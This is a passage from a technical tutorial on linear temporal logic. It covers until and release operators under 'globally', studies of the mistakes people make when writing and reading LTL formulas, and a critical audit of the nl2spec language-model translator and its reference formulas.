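G (p W q) ≡ G (p ∨ q)

Suppose `G (p W q)` holds. `p W q` can hold in a state only if p or q holds there, so `p ∨ q` holds in every state. Conversely, suppose `p ∨ q` holds in every state, and consider any state. If q holds there or later, take the first such occurrence. q is false in every state from the chosen one until that occurrence, so p holds in each of them, and `p U q` holds in the chosen state. If q never holds from the chosen state onward, p holds in every state from there on, so `G p` holds there. Either way, `p W q` holds in the chosen state.

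The version with strong until follows from `p U q` = `(p W q) ∧ F q`, because a G in front of a conjunction applies to each part:

G (p U q)
≡ G (p W q) ∧ G F q
≡ G (p ∨ q) ∧ G F q

G requires p again as soon as q stops being true, so p can be false only in states where q is true. With U, q must also be true infinitely often.

Duret-Lutz's library uses the same shortcut. Inside a G, it reduces `f W g` to a check that f or g holds in each state. For `f U g`, it also records a promise that g will hold whenever it relies on f alone, and it rejects any run that keeps making that promise forever. *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) proves a more general rule for untils that need to hold only from some point on. The simplest case is `F G (p U q)` ≡ `G F q ∧ F G (p W q)`.

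Adding the G improves the factory arm's specification. `G (locked W clear)` is equivalent to `G (locked ∨ clear)`, so the arm may be unlocked only while the cell is clear. Without the G, the trace {locked} {clear} { } { } … passes, even though the arm is still unlocked after a worker walks back in. `G (locked U clear)` also requires the cell to be clear infinitely often, which the arm cannot ensure.

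For the hospital robot, adding G makes the formula too strict. `G (¬e W c)` means `G (e → c)`, so the robot may be in the laboratory only while the supervisor is giving clearance. The formula is false on { } { } {c} {e} {e} …, where the robot waits properly, gets a brief clearance signal and goes in. Putting G in front of an until therefore tends to work when the end event lasts, such as a cell being clear, and to be wrong when it is a momentary signal.

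Prasad and colleagues' slides also show the motor sentence with a G in front, as `G (on U (¬on ∧ dest))`. By the equivalence, this is

G (on ∨ dest) ∧ G F (¬on ∧ dest)

The formula allows the motor to be off only at the destination, and requires the robot to be there with its motor off infinitely often. A robot that makes one delivery, drives home and parks with its motor off violates it. The "always" in "always on until it reaches the destination" covers the journey, so a formula for a single trip should omit the G.

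An overlapping until is even worse under G, because `G (q R p)` is equivalent to `G p`. Release requires p in the state where it starts, and G makes it start in every state. `G (curtain R locked)` would therefore keep the gate locked forever.

### Starting the until with a trigger

The usual repair is to name the event that starts the rule:

G (t → (p W q))

The condition p applies from each t until the next q and then lapses until t happens again. For "When the alarm goes off, sound the horn until somebody acknowledges it", the formula is `G (alarm → (horn W ack))`. Two traces separate it from the versions without a trigger:

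| Trace | `horn W ack` | `G (horn W ack)` | `G (alarm → (horn W ack))` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {alarm, horn} {ack} { } { } … | true | false | true |
| {alarm, horn} {ack} {alarm} { } … | true | false | false |

`G (horn W ack)` fails on the first trace because it requires the horn to start again right after the acknowledgement. `horn W ack` holds on the second trace, where the horn stays silent during the second alarm.

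If the end event has to happen, U replaces W, as in Eisner and Fisman's `G (send → (busy U received))`. Adding X delays the start by one state. Doulos' *Temporal Logic* explains the PSL rule `always req -> next (ack until grant)`, which is `G (req → X (ack W grant))` in LTL. After a request, ack must be on from the next cycle until the grant. If the grant comes in that next cycle, the request doesn't require ack at all.

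Each new trigger starts its own check, even while earlier ones are still running, and a single end event closes all of them. The trace

{send, busy} {send, busy} {received} { } { } …

satisfies Eisner and Fisman's formula with two messages and one receipt. If every message needs its own receipt, the propositions have to identify the messages.

A trigger that lasts causes a different problem. If the alarm is still active after somebody has acknowledged it, it triggers the rule again and the horn must restart. In the extreme case of an alarm that is always on, the triggered formula amounts to `G (horn W ack)`. The remedy is to trigger the rule only when the alarm begins:

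(alarm → (horn W ack)) ∧ G ((¬alarm ∧ X alarm) → X (horn W ack))

The first part covers an alarm that is already active in T₀.

The end event needs the same attention. If the acknowledgement button jams, `ack` is true in every state, so `horn W ack` is true at once for every alarm and the horn never has to sound. Only a new press should count. The up edge `¬ack ∧ X ack` identifies a new press, but it is true one state before the button goes down, so with W the horn could stop a state too early. Release closes that gap:

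G (alarm → ((¬ack ∧ X ack) R horn))

With a jammed button there is no new press, and the horn keeps sounding until somebody repairs the button and presses it again.

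## What people get wrong when they write and read the formulas

Experienced people misread these operators too. Greenman and colleagues began their study after a speaker introduced LTL in a research talk on robot planning and made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They knew of no in-depth study of misconceptions about temporal logic, so they spent two years collecting answers from students and researchers.

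### Four rounds of questions

Greenman and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, participants wrote a formula for an English sentence. In the second, they described a formula in English. In the third, they decided whether a given trace satisfied a given formula.

| Round | Participants | Questions per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (spring 2020) | 90 students | up to 10 translations in each direction |
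| 2 (spring 2021) | 57 students | 5 to write, 5 to describe, 9 traces |
| 3 (summer 2021) | 29 researchers | 2 to write, 3 to describe, 4 traces |
| 4 (spring 2022) | 11 students, thinking aloud | 5 to write, 5 to describe, 9 traces |

Round 1 served to find good questions. Experts tend to overlook what learners find hard, so the students answered each other's questions and added new ones, and software steered them towards questions that had caused disagreement. Three of the five sentences in the later writing task came from students. With the formulas they call for, the five are:

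- Whenever red is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after: `G (red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red))`
- Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first: `¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)`
- Red cannot stay on for three states in a row: `G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ X X red)`
- Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later: `G (red → F blue)`
- Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off: `red U G ¬red`

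Two researchers sorted the wrong answers using a code book of eleven labels, which they revised 18 times. In a final test on 28 formulas, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They concede that a high score shows only that they share the same biases, not that they are unbiased.

### Error rates in the three tasks

| Wrong answers | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
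| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Describing a formula | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judging a trace | about 12% | about 3% | about 14% |

The last row is a calculation from the number of labelled errors, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

Writing formulas was clearly the hardest task, and a specification depends on it. The 47% error rate for round 2 is a little high, since it appears to include the 18 formulas that fit a reasonable but unintended reading of the sentence. Without them, the rate is about 41%.

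The figures for describing formulas probably overstate how well participants understood them. Someone who sees `red U green` can write "red is on until green is on", which is correct but doesn't show what the person takes "until" to mean. Greenman and colleagues added the trace questions after round 1 partly for this reason.

The researchers' 28% comes from only 58 formulas, but it matters outside the classroom because people with similar training write the examples used to test machine translators. Five experts wrote them for nl2spec, a translator based on language models. Reference formulas written by experts could also be wrong.

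### The most common errors

Each cell gives the number of errors in rounds 2, 3 and 4, in that order. The rounds differ in size, with 285, 58 and 55 written formulas; 285, 87 and 55 descriptions; and 513, 116 and 99 trace judgements.

| Error | Writing | Describing | Judging traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G missing or added | 47, 7, 10 | 13, 5, 4 | 3, 0, 1 |
| F missing or added | 10, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 0 | 12, 0, 2 |
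| Answer too weak in some other way | 30, 4, 8 | 6, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Right condition, wrong state | 11, 3, 3 | 18, 3, 3 | 7, 1, 0 |
| U read as weak until | 2, 0, 0 | 26, 2, 6 | 29, 2, 9 |
| U taken to end its first condition | 0, 0, 0 | 15, 1, 5 | 9, 1, 1 |

In every round, 12% to 18% of the written formulas had a missing or added G. People mostly left G out when writing formulas and mostly added it when describing them. For example, `red → X X X red` means only that if red is on in T₀, it is on in T₃. Most of the G errors in the describing task came from this formula, which participants took to apply to every state. The trace { } {red} { } { } … satisfies the formula because red is off at the start, but it violates `G(red → X X X red)`.

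If an author leaves out the G and a reviewer reads one into the formula, they will agree on the wrong meaning, and the model checker will check only T₀.

Some participants made a similar mistake with F. In one question, participants had to say whether the bare formula `red` holds on a trace where red is off in the first state and on in all the others. It doesn't, but someone who reads `red` as "red comes on at some point" will answer yes.

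"Right condition, wrong state" errors include what Greenman and colleagues call the "and then" problem. In English, "x and y" can mean that y comes after x, and a few participants wrote `x ∧ y` where they needed `x ∧ X y`. More participants made the equivalent mistake with implication, writing `x → y` where they needed `x → X y`. PSL has an implication operator whose right side starts one state later, and the researchers take their results as support for that operator.

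The table omits one frequent error, the misuse of F, G or U. In round 2, 22 written formulas contained this error, usually an extra operator.

### Misreadings of "until" that don't show up in writing

Until-errors are common in the two reading tasks and almost absent in writing, but this doesn't mean that people can write "until" correctly. Only two of the five expected formulas contain a U, and a correct formula can hide the misconception, as `(x U y) ∧ F y` does. Greenman and colleagues say the written formulas gave them little confidence in the participants' grasp of U, since many misuses of it were given other labels.

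A formula from the describing task exposes the misreadings much better:

(red U blue) ∧ G red

The formula `(G red) & (red U blue)` means that red is always on and that blue comes on at some point. Readers who think that `U` is weak will describe it as "red is always on", because a weak until adds nothing to `G red`. Readers who think that red must go off when blue comes on will find the formula contradictory.

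The published figures for the task of describing formulas are inconsistent. According to the text, half of the round 2 students and 9 of the 11 students in round 4 read U as weak until, but the table for that task lists 26 and 6 errors. The table for the trace questions lists 29 and 9. Since 29 of 57 is just over half, the text most likely gives the trace results by mistake, and 6 is the better figure for round 4. For the same task, the text also reports eight answers that were too weak in some other way, but the table lists seven.

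The two researchers who read U as weak until in the trace questions also shouldn't be treated as an error rate of 2 out of 29. Each researcher saw four randomly selected trace questions, so some probably never had to distinguish weak until from strong until.

### "On in exactly one state"

A typical wrong answer to the second sentence was

F (red ∧ X G ¬red)

This formula requires a red state with no red after it, but does not restrict the states before it. The writer seems to have assumed that F stops at the first red state. Four researchers (two of them from formal methods), twelve students in round 2 and three in round 4 made this kind of error. Greenman and colleagues also found the assumption in a published robotics paper, and they suggest that designers of new logics add an operator that does stop at the first occurrence.

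Another answer was closer to the right idea:

(¬red U red) ∧ F (red → X G ¬red)

Greenman and colleagues explain that its two halves can refer to different red states, so anything may happen in between. The formula is in fact weaker than that. An implication is true wherever its left side is false, so the second half holds as soon as there is any state without red, and red may go on blinking forever. Their explanation would fit a version with ∧ in place of the arrow. This table compares the two answers with the correct formula:

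| Red light | Trace | Correct formula | First answer | Second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On once | { } {red} { } { } … | true | true | true |
| On twice | {red} { } {red} { } { } … | false | true | true |
| Blinks forever | {red} { } {red} { } {red} … | false | false | true |

Moving `X G ¬red` inside the until, next to its second `red`, gives the correct formula.

### An "unsatisfiable" formula that can be satisfied

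Among the formulas with one operator too many, a common one was

G red U ¬red

Here the G applies only to the first `red`. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, meaning that no trace can make it true. Their own truth conditions give a different result, although the derivation below is not in their paper. The formula is true if there is some k such that red is off in Tₖ and, for every j < k, `G red` holds from Tⱼ onwards.

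If k = 0, there is no earlier state, so it is enough that red is off in T₀. If k is 1 or more, `G red` must hold at T₀, so red is on in every state, including Tₖ. But red is off in Tₖ, so this case is impossible. The formula therefore reduces to `¬red`, which constrains only the first state. The trace { } {red} {red} {red} … satisfies it.

If no trace satisfied the formula, a planner could never find a plan, and somebody would investigate. But a formula that means `¬red` only requires the red light to be off in the first state, and the planner can do anything after that.

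### "After" and the change to Alloy

Some wrong formulas came from the notation. In round 2, the students wrote in Electrum, which adds temporal operators to the modelling language Alloy and at the time used the word `after` for X. One student translated the blinking-light sentence as

always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)

In English, "after" connects two events, and the student used it that way. Electrum's `after` takes only one argument, the part that follows it. Electrum also inserted an "and" between any two terms separated by a space. It therefore read the formula as

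G (red ∧ X ¬red ∧ ¬red ∧ X red)

which requires red to be on and off at once. Electrum accepted it without an error message. As a requirement, it would fail on every design, which somebody would notice. As an assumption about the environment, it would make every check pass.

Greenman and colleagues reported the problem to the Alloy Board, which agreed to insert the "and" only at line breaks. Under the new rule, the student's formula is a syntax error. The researchers also renamed the operator `next_state` in their next course, and their data suggest this helped.

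### Finite traces, experts and beginners

Three of the four rounds drew participants from one course at one university, taught by the same instructor. The participants worked on short formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive, without a solver to check the formulas, which might have caught some of the errors. Real specifications are longer and give people more chances to go wrong, so it is hard to tell whether error rates in practice would be higher or lower.

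In a later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues included more kinds of participants and collected over 3,000 answers in five surveys. Three surveys were about LTLf, which is LTL for finite traces, and asked for many answers in both LTLf and LTL. The other two were about ordinary LTL and were given in an embedded systems course, one before the LTL lecture and one after.

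| Participants | Writing | Describing | Judging traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 students of LTLf, 2023 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| 18 students of LTLf, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| 24 people from an LTLf research symposium | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| 31 beginners, before the lecture | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| 24 beginners, after the lecture | 63% | 39% | 20% |

Writing was again the hardest task for every group. The symposium group did worse than the students, who had just had a lecture on LTLf. The organisers gave the symposium group 15 minutes and no explanation of the logic, and only 11 of its members said they knew LTLf well. The 2023 students had also answered 92% of the questions correctly in an earlier survey on ordinary LTL. The 2022 rates therefore depend on more than the logic itself, and recent teaching probably makes a large difference.

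The assumption that F finds the first occurrence appeared again, in 24 answers from 14 people. Eight of the answers came from the symposium.

The beginners also had a problem that had been rare in 2022. Some of them believed that X covers every state up to the one it refers to, so that `X X X red` means three red states. For "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", eleven of their answers had the form

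G ¬X X X red

This formula forbids red in every state from T₃ onwards. It accepts {red} {red} {red} { } { } …, where red is on three times in a row, and rejects { } { } { } {red} { } { } …, where red is on once. Greenman and colleagues suspect that this misconception is easy to correct, because it hardly appeared among students who had had more teaching.

People also made errors specific to finite traces, most often about how long a trace has to be. On an infinite trace, `G (red → X (¬red ∧ X red))` describes a light that blinks forever once it has come on. On a finite trace, the last red state would need another red state two states later, so the formula is true only if red never comes on. Seven answers missed this, including one that only required the trace to have at least three states.

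Two of the beginners translated "green is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off" as `G green U G ¬green`, which sounds right when read aloud. The 2024 paper explains that the first G would require green in every state. But, as in the derivation for `G red U ¬red`, the first G matters only if the until ends later than T₀, and in that case the formula contradicts itself. The formula is therefore equivalent to `G ¬green`, which forbids green from ever coming on.

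### The LTL Tutor

The same research group turned its list of errors into a free online tutor, which Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe. It generates a random formula, translates it into English and offers several formulas to choose from. Each wrong option is the correct formula with one known misconception built in. For a rule that each time the engine is on, the headlight has to be on in that state or a later one, the options might be:

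- Correct: `G (engine → F headlight)`
- G left out: `engine → F headlight`
- F left out: `G (engine → headlight)`
- G replaced by F: `F (engine → F headlight)`

The tutor shows a trace that illustrates the mistake and keeps a score for each misconception, giving recent mistakes more weight. It then generates more formulas with the operators the learner finds difficult. It waits for at least five wrong answers before explaining the learner's most likely misconception in general terms, because a single wrong click could be a slip.

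By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 530 (23.4%) wrong. The most frequent errors were a missing or imagined G (28.7% of the wrong answers), otherwise assuming a formula is stronger than it is (23.6%), and confusion about which states F, G and U apply to (19.3%). The same three errors were the most frequent in the round 2 writing task, in the same order.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tutor can only record errors that its authors already knew about, and it deliberately gives learners more questions of the kinds they get wrong. Some of its English is also hard to understand. It translates `F (n → G z)` as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", and we can learn little about a learner's logic from a wrong answer to such a question.

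The tutor's data probably also understate the confusion about weak until. Its published rule for that misconception turns `p U q` into `(p U q) ∧ F q`, which is equivalent and so can't serve as a wrong option. A trace on which p holds forever and q never happens would be a better test.

### Other notations

If LTL is this hard to write, a different notation might help. In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, Czepa and Zdun compared how well people understand existing specifications in three notations: LTL, the ready-made property specification patterns of Dwyer and colleagues, and an event processing language, which is used to detect combinations of events in a stream of data.

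*Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language and property specification patterns* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) reports a follow-up experiment in which 215 participants wrote specifications of rules in these three notations. The pattern-based specifications were the most correct overall, although more advanced participants seemed to do equally well with patterns and the event processing language.

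This supports giving patterns to people who rarely use LTL. But a pattern can only prevent errors in building the formula. An engineer who picks "absence before clearance" for the hospital robot still gets the conditional reading, under which the robot may enter if clearance never comes.

### Checking a whole specification

All of these studies used short formulas, but a reviewer usually has to decide whether a specification as a whole keeps a system safe. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag, in which a blue team has to fetch a flag without running into red players. A specification in signal temporal logic restricted the blue team's movements. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan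 could satisfy it.

On average, they were right in 45% of cases, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. It is a problem for safety work because a specification that allows a losing plan is too weak, and reviewers need to catch such specifications.

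Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or decision trees made no significant difference, and neither did the length or nesting of the formulas. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The task was harder than translating one sentence because participants had to think about every plan the specification allowed. People seem to do much better when they consider one trace at a time. In their 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues describe a study in which people with essentially no knowledge of LTL narrowed down candidate formulas just by classifying traces. They needed a median of 8 classifications for three candidates, 10 for seven and 13 for nine.

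## nl2spec: translating a sentence piece by piece

A reviewer can check a translation phrase by phrase as well as trace by trace. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a translator of the same name, in which a large language model links phrases of an English requirement to fragments of the LTL formula. A user who finds a wrong fragment can correct it and have the model translate the sentence again, which should be easier than rewriting the whole formula.

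### A prompt with two worked examples

nl2spec uses an existing language model without any further training. The software sends the model a prompt, a text that explains the task and ends with the sentence to translate. The prompt opens with an instruction to translate English into LTL and explain the translation step by step. A short glossary follows, in which X means "next", U "until", G "globally" and F "finally", and then a list of the operators that the formula may contain. The list does not include weak until, so the model can only express it by writing out something like `(p U q) ∨ G p`.

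Next come two worked examples. The first translates "Globally if a holds then c is true until b". Before the final formula, it gives an explanation in English and then a dictionary that links phrases to fragments:

| Phrase | Fragment |
| --- | --- |
| "a holds" | `a` |
| "c is true until b" | `c U b` |
| "if a holds then c is true until b" | `a → c U b` |
| "Globally" | `G` |

Cosler and colleagues call each of these pairs a sub-translation. A fragment need not be a complete formula, as the last row shows. Phrases can overlap, and the dictionary doesn't have to cover the whole sentence.

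The second example translates "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" and ends with `G r → F g`, which lacks brackets. By the usual rules, G applies only to `r`, so the formula means that if there is a request in every state, there will be a grant at some point. The trace {r} { } { } … satisfies it although no grant ever follows. The intended formula is clearly `G (r → F g)`. The first example also lacks the brackets it needs. The outputs printed in the paper are bracketed correctly, so the examples may have done little harm, but a model that imitated them exactly would make one of students' most common errors, applying G to only part of the rule.

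### Votes and corrections

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. nl2spec sends the prompt several times, counts how often each sub-translation appears, and turns these counts into confidence scores. It preselects the sub-translation with the highest score and lists the alternatives in a drop-down menu.

In their evaluation, Cosler and colleagues used three runs, so a fragment could get at most three votes. The runs probably resembled each other because the temperature was fairly low, at 0.2. The score measures how consistently the model answers, not whether the answer is right. If all three runs turn "until" into U, U gets the top score even if the writer meant weak until.

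The user then works in a loop:

1. The user enters a sentence and, if they like, some sub-translations of their own.
2. The software adds both to the prompt and queries the model.
3. The user sees the formula, the sub-translations and their scores.
4. The user either approves the formula or adds, edits or deletes sub-translations, and the software goes back to step 2.

The software puts the pieces into the prompt as "given translations" instead of assembling the formula from them, and the model writes the whole formula again. Cosler and colleagues took 11 sentences that one model, Codex, had translated correctly and another, Bloom, had not, and gave Bloom the sub-translations that Codex had produced. Bloom then translated 4 of the 11 correctly, including "Whenever a is enabled, b is enabled three steps later". It still got the other seven wrong, even though the same pieces had accompanied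 a correct formula from Codex. Good pieces help, but a user who has checked all of them still has to check the final formula.

The loop ends when the user approves the formula, so the method depends on the user being able to read LTL fragments.

### Results on 36 sentences

To test nl2spec, Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences they thought would be hard for a neural translator, together with the correct formulas. Each requirement had to fit into one sentence and use only the propositions a, b, c, d and e. The experts worked in a shared document to avoid duplicates and produced 36 examples.

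| Translator | First try | With examples from the set | After interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nl2spec with Codex | 16 (44.4%) | 21 (58.3%) | 31 (86.1%) |
| nl2spec with GPT-3.5-turbo | 12 (33.3%) | 17 (47.2%) | 21 (58.3%) |
| nl2spec with Bloom | 5 (13.8%) | – | – |
| T5, a smaller model trained for the task | 2 (5.5%) | – | – |
| A translator limited to ready-made patterns | 1 (2.7%) | – | – |

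These models are old, and later studies use much newer ones. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained further on program code, and the experiments used its 2022 edition. Bloom was an open model with 176 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the available successor to GPT-3 when the paper came out. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, report up to 92.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 on a filtered version of the set, scored under finite-trace LTL. The 2023 scores are therefore a poor guide to what a model can do now, but the sentences and the editing method are of more lasting interest.

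The 58.3% for Codex is inflated because the prompt for that run contained four examples drawn at random from the 36 test sentences, and those four stayed in the test. Codex had previously failed on three of them. If it got all four right with the answers in the prompt, its score on the other 32 sentences rose only from 15 to 17.

The 86.1% is a best case for a different reason, which is that the people correcting the translations apparently knew the intended meaning. Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves, and they counted a translation as correct only if it matched the expert's meaning. By editing sub-translations, they corrected 15 of the 20 sentences that Codex first got wrong, in at most three rounds and 1.86 on average. The study did not test whether the five experts who supplied the sentences, or anyone else, could find and correct a wrong translation. A user who doesn't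 know the right formula might approve a wrong one in the first round.

The paper counts at least 9 of the 36 sentences as ambiguous, but a translation was scored as correct only if it matched the expert's reading. That reading is harder to identify because the sentences use letters instead of describing a machine, so a translator can't use knowledge of the machine to choose between readings.

### "In the next two steps", "as well" and "again"

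One expert wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" and meant

G (a → (b ∨ X b))

nl2spec produced `G (a → X X b)`. Neither is the most obvious reading. The expert's formula counts the current state as the first of the two steps and is satisfied if b holds in either of them. The model's formula requires b exactly two states later. At least two other readings are plausible: that b holds in both of the states after a, and that it holds in at least one of them. If a holds only in T₀, the formulas compare like this:

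| Trace | `b ∨ X b` | `X X b` | `X b ∧ X X b` | `X b ∨ X X b` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b} { } { } { } … | true | false | false | false |
| {a} {b} { } { } … | true | false | false | true |
| {a} { } {b} { } … | false | true | false | true |

The third trace alone distinguishes the expert's formula from the model's, and the three traces together distinguish all four formulas. "Must hold in the next two steps" sounds most like `X b ∧ X X b`, at least if b is a condition such as "the brake is on". A translator that chose this reading would have been marked wrong.

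The next error is a mistranslation of an unambiguous sentence. For "Whenever a holds, b holds as well", nl2spec produced `G (a ∧ b)`, which requires both a and b in every state. The correct formula, `G (a → b)`, requires b only in states where a holds. Cosler and colleagues fixed the translation by changing the fragment for "b holds as well" to `→ b`. The edit is short, but whoever makes it has to know that "whenever" calls for an implication and that a fragment can be an implication without its left side.

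"Once a happened, b won't happen again" was one of the five sentences that editing did not fix, so somebody had to translate it by hand. Its reference formula is

G (a → X G ¬b)

The sentence contains none of the words in the prompt's glossary. The outer G and the arrow have to come from "once", and `X G ¬b` has to come from "won't happen again". The X comes from "again", which suggests that b may still happen at the same time as a. On the trace {a, b} { } { } …, the reference formula `G (a → X G ¬b)` is true and `G (a → G ¬b)` is false. "Again" could also mean that b has happened before. On {a} {b} { } { } …, b first happens after a, so strictly speaking it hasn't happened again, but the reference formula is false.

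Cosler and colleagues illustrate unclear operator precedence with the sentence "a holds until b holds or always a holds", but both readings mean the same thing. The expert wrote `(a U b) ∨ G a`, and nl2spec produced `a U (b ∨ G a)`. These are two standard ways to write weak until, so exactly the same traces satisfy them and the translation needed no correction. If it was counted among the 20 failures, Codex's score on the first try should have been 17 of 36, or 47.2%.

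Precedence would have mattered if the second condition had used a different proposition. For example, "a holds until b holds or always c holds" can be read as `a U (b ∨ G c)` or `(a U b) ∨ G c`, and the trace {a} {c} {c} {c} … satisfies only the first.

### Checking the reference formulas

The scores depend on the formulas being correct, and the experts who write them can make mistakes. Saha and colleagues audited four datasets, including this one, and removed a total of 18 pairs because the formula was wrong, trivially true or false, or had a different meaning on finite traces. The checks below apply the definitions of the operators to some of the published formulas, and do not come from that audit or the nl2spec paper.

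For "a can only happen if b happened before", the prompt with examples from the set gives `¬a U b`. This is a strong until, so a run in which neither event ever happens violates the formula but satisfies the sentence. The formula is also slightly too weak, because it allows a and b to happen together, while the sentence requires b to happen first. Another expert formula in the same set avoids both problems. It translates "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand", which is the same rule with a and b swapped. Swapping them back gives `F a → (¬a U (b ∧ ¬a))`.

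| Trace | `¬a U b` | `F a → (¬a U (b ∧ ¬a))` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| { } { } { } … | false | true |
| {a, b} { } { } … | true | false |
| {b} {a} { } … | true | true |

The set therefore gives two formulas with different meanings for the same kind of requirement. A translator that translated both sentences the same way would get at least one wrong.

A faulty formula does more damage in a prompt than in a test, because the model may copy it. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a translator that looks up similar examples and adds them to its prompt. When the researchers changed the formula stored with one example, the translation of a matching sentence also changed. An example that pairs "only if … before" with strong until could therefore lead the model to translate every similar rule the same way.

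The example that opens the nl2spec paper has a related problem. The sentence begins with "Globally" and says that two grants, g0 and g1, "do not hold at the same time until it is allowed". Cosler and colleagues describe this translation as correct:

G (¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a)

By the equivalence for a G in front of an until, it means

G ((g0 ∧ g1) → a) ∧ G F a

The first half says that the two grants may coincide only while permission is being given. The second half says that permission must come again and again forever, which the sentence hardly asks for. Replacing U with W removes that demand. If a single permission is supposed to lift the ban for good, the G has to go as well:

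| Trace | `G (¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a)` | `G (¬(g0 ∧ g1) W a)` | `¬(g0 ∧ g1) W a` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {g0} {g1} {g0} {g1} … | false | true | true |
| {a} {g0, g1} { } { } … | false | false | true |

On the first trace, the system gives the two grants one at a time. Nobody gives permission for both at once because none is needed. This run still violates the published formula.

Three of the five sentences that needed translation by hand have reference formulas that don't fit them. The formula for "a releases b" is

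(b U (b ∧ ¬a)) ∨ G b

Release requires b to hold up to and including the first state in which a holds, so the correct version has `b ∧ a` inside the brackets. The extra negation, which looks like a slip, turns `a R b` into `¬a R b`. On {b} { } { } …, the published formula is true even though b stops and a never holds. On {a, b} { } { } …, it is false even though a releases b in the first state.

The other two sentences are about a tolerance of two steps. One is "not a holds at most two timestamps", and the other, in garbled English, says that a must always hold but has "two timestamps to recover". Both have the formula

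¬G ¬(a ∧ X a)

which is the same as `F (a ∧ X a)`: at some point, a holds in two states in a row. Under this formula, a can hold twice and then stay false forever. If the limit is two false states in a row, the formula should be

G (a ∨ X a ∨ X X a)

The trace {a} {a} { } { } … satisfies only the published formula, and {a} { } {a} { } … satisfies only the corrected one. The formulas differ by more than a single missing or misplaced symbol. Andresel and colleagues found the garbled sentence incomprehensible even with its reference formula beside it, and they think any translator would inevitably get it wrong.

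A translator that handled these three sentences sensibly would fail on all of them, so it could score at most 33 of 36. This also casts some doubt on Cosler and colleagues' explanation that editing left five failures because the language was highly complex. For "a releases b", a correct translation of the operator would not have matched the target.

Other reference formulas are defensible but pick one reading of several:

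- "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" has the formula `G (¬(a ∧ b) → F c)`. Andresel and colleagues point out that the condition could also be `¬a ∧ ¬b`. If a always holds and b and c never do, the reference formula is false and the other reading is true.
- "One of the following aps will hold at all instances: a,b,c", where "aps" are atomic propositions, has the formula `G (a ∨ b ∨ c)`. It could also mean that one particular proposition holds throughout, which is `G a ∨ G b ∨ G c`. The trace {a} {b} {c} {a} {b} {c} … satisfies only the first.
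- A rule for what follows b, namely that from the next step "c holds until a holds or always c holds", has the formula `b → X ((c U a) ∨ G c)`. With no G in front, it applies only if b holds in T₀. On { } {b} { } { } …, it is true, although neither c nor a follows b.

The last formula translates the sentence word for word, since the sentence begins with "if" and contains no "whenever". But a rule that begins with "if" usually applies every time its condition holds.

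### What a user can see in the pieces

Editing works best when the error is within one phrase. A dictionary entry that pairs "b must hold in the next two steps" with `X X b` puts the doubtful words next to their formula. A user who meant "now or in the next state" has a good chance of noticing the mistake if they can read `X X b`. But the beginners in Greenman's later study who misread chains of Xs would have taken it to mean that b holds in both steps, and might well have approved it.

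A missing G is harder to spot because often no phrase in the sentence corresponds to it. Another prompt from the nl2spec project, written for a smart home, contains the sentence "Lights are only on if somebody is in the room". According to the prompt's explanation, the rule implicitly applies at all times, but the dictionary has only three entries, for the lights, the person and "only if". If the model left out the G, those entries would be the same.

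The dictionary translates "only if" as `↔`, so the lights must be on whenever somebody is in the room, even if that person is asleep. The sentence only requires `→`, and a careful reader can catch the mistake by reading the dictionary.

"Until" is the worst case. An entry that pairs "c is true until b" with `c U b` matches word for word, but it doesn't show what happens if b is never true. The glossary in the prompt doesn't help, since it explains U only as "until". Many of the students in Greenman's first study took U to be weak, and they would have had no reason to edit this entry.

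A user who already knows that U is strong can enter `(c U b) ∨ G c` as the translation of the phrase, and the model will probably use it. The interface allows this correction but doesn't show users why they might need it. For the rule about the two grants, even understanding each piece perfectly might not be enough. "Globally" corresponds to G, "do not hold at the same time" to `¬(g0 ∧ g1)`, and "until it is allowed" to `U a`. The requirement that permission be granted infinitely often arises only when G and U are combined, and no single entry in the dictionary contains both.

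## Lang2LTL: translating navigation commands for a robot

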